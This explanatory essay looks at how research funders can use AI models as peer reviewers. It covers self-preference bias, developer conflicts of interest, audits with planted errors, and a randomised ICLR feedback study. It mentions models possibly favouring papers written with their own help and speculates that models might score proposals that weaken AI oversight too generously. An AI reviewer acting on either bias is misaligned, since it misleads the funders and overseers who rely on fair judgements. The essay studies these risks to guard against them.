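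GPT models had helped produce 62.5% of the 48 accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude had each helped produce a third. GPT's high share is not a sign of favouritism, because GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer and many authors use GPT. Testing for favouritism requires comparing how different models score the same papers. Suppose model A gives papers written with A an average of 4.6 and papers written with B an average of 4.3, while model B gives the same two groups 4.4 and 4.5. If the first group were simply better, both models should score it higher by about the same margin. Instead, A scores it 0.3 points higher and B scores it 0.1 points lower. This 0.4-point difference is evidence that one or both models favour papers written with their own help, and the test doesn't require knowing which papers were really better.

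A similar problem arises when one team builds both the author and the reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system that produces AI research and an automated reviewer that assesses its papers. The reviewer combines five assessments from a single OpenAI model. Its rate of agreement with ICLR's decisions, averaged across accepted and rejected papers, was 69%, compared with 66% for people in the NeurIPS experiment. This is good evidence that the reviewer can predict how people will judge human-written papers, but weaker evidence about how well it judges AI-written papers, which may have faults that are rare in human papers and that another model tends to overlook.

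There is less evidence on whether a model favours its developer. The best test is again from Wen and colleagues, who added the names of famous laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas. Their system's accuracy held up. This is encouraging about prestige in general, but the test used ten laboratories and one system based on an OpenAI model, so it could have missed a small preference for OpenAI. Models might also rate proposals that would weaken oversight of AI too generously, or those that would strengthen it too harshly, but this is still speculation.

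Funders can guard against bias in AI reviewers without first proving it, as they already do with people. NIH excludes an applicant's colleagues without showing that any particular colleague would be unfair. Funders could apply the same rule to AI by treating a model as an employee of the company that developed it. If that company, its staff or a direct competitor would gain or lose from a proposal, the funder would use another developer's model or none. Li found that human reviewers close to an applicant brought useful knowledge as well as bias, but funders should lose little expertise by switching models, because the replacement was probably trained on much the same published research.

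Before assigning a proposal, the funder should know which model and version it is using, who paid for it, and whether the applicant used a model from the same family to write the proposal. AAAI disclosed that OpenAI, a conference sponsor, had donated the computing credits for the AI reviews. Nothing in the survey suggests that this affected any paper, but authors whose work competed with OpenAI's had good reason to want to know about the donation.

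Switching to another company's model removes the financial interest but not the errors that models from different companies share. For research on overseeing AI, the interest may remain too, because every developer has a stake in how strictly people control its products. A funder would be wise to let AI check the technical claims in such proposals and leave the funding decision to people. Many of the people best qualified to decide have worked for an AI company or hope to, so they would need to declare their interests too.

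### What a machine can check

The best argument for AI reviewers is how thoroughly a funder can test them. No human reviewer would agree to read 30 papers in four versions each to test how many planted errors they miss. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran this test on twelve AI systems, using 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They planted 357 errors, ranging from small numerical slips to abstracts that contradicted the results, and had each system review clean copies to see how often it raised false alarms.

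The choice of model mattered most. Given the same instructions, the best of three leading models found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than the worst. The best system on the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, caught 81% of errors. Two small models designed for reviewing caught less than 3%, even on machine learning papers, though one was trained on about 79,000 past conference reviews. Their size may explain much of the failure, but a model can evidently learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find mistakes. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%.

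Tools helped where the model could not reliably work something out unaided. On the astrophysics papers, a Claude model caught 79% of numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could also run code. SKEPTHICAL, a system the researchers built, had to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of misrepresented citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. SKEPTHICAL's advantage disappeared on the machine learning papers, apparently because the models had already learned the literature. AI reviewers may therefore have more knowledge of AI research than of most other fields.

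AI reviewers can also be good critics by human standards. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, scientists rated 60% of a GPT-5.2 reviewer's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those by each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were new, in that no person had raised them. The cap of five criticisms probably helped the AI, which could offer its strongest points while people also listed minor ones. The AI reviewers made more factual mistakes than the best human reviewers, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions or had lost track of something in a long document.

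But planted errors test only part of a reviewer's job. Suppose a team applies for a grant to build a tool that detects when an AI model is concealing information. A machine can check only some of the claims in the proposal.

| Claim in the proposal | What an AI can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot tool caught 80% of test cases | Run the code on the team's data | Whether the test cases resemble real concealment |
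| Earlier tools fail on long conversations | Retrieve the cited papers and read them | Whether fixing this would matter |
| A proof limits the rate of false alarms | Check the proof with software | Whether its assumptions hold for real models |
| The project needs 2,000 conversations | Recalculate the sample size | Whether the answer is worth the cost |

An AI could approve everything in the middle column for a proposal that nobody should fund, or find an error in one that is well worth funding once the team corrects it. Reporting the checks separately from opinions, instead of combining them in a single score, lets the panel see which kind of objection it is dealing with.

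Another option is for AI to comment on the reviews and leave the proposals to people. ICLR tested this in 2025 in a randomised study, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). Thakkar and colleagues assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to receive private AI feedback on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. All 100 came from reviewers who had accepted most of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was surely smaller.

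The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to receive feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The feedback could still have helped the conference choose better papers without changing the acceptance rate, but the study did not measure this. Giving reviewers AI feedback is one of the safer uses of AI for a funder that wants clearer reviews but doesn't want AI to have any say in funding decisions.

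### The first tests to require

A funder that can't judge AI research should first test the AI reviewer on proposals with planted flaws. It can ask past applicants to damage copies of their own proposals, for instance by removing a necessary comparison or citing a paper for something it doesn't show. The AI and some human reviewers then review both the damaged copies and clean ones. With 400 flaws, the measured detection rate will usually be within five percentage points of the true rate. Because an AI that objects to everything will catch every flaw, the funder should also set a maximum rate of false alarms before the test.

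The same results show whether several AI reviewers are worth more than one. Suppose two models each miss 40% of the flaws. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss 16%. If they actually both miss 30%, their error correlation is:

ρ = (0.30 − 0.40²) ÷ (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.58

Ten such models would count as about 1.6 independent reviewers. Some flaws are hard for everyone to spot, so the funder should also calculate the same correlation between two people, and between a person and a model. If the mixed pair has the lowest correlation, the funder should add only one AI to a human panel.

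The funder next tests whether changing something irrelevant to the science changes the score. It removes the applicants' names, replaces the AI company in the proposal with a competitor, or has a different model rewrite the text. It should run each version several times and compare the average scores. An average shift of 0.3 points matters a great deal if many proposals lie within 0.3 points of the cut-off.

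Testing an AI for conservatism takes longer. The funder needs pairs of ideas whose results came out after the model's training data ended. It can measure how unusual each idea was without knowing the field, by counting new combinations of keywords, as Boudreau's team did. If the AI picks the winner in 75% of the pairs where the more familiar idea won, but in only 45% of those where the more unusual idea won, it is biased towards the familiar. With 100 pairs of each kind, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The funder could still use that AI to run code and check citations, but should not let it score or reject proposals.
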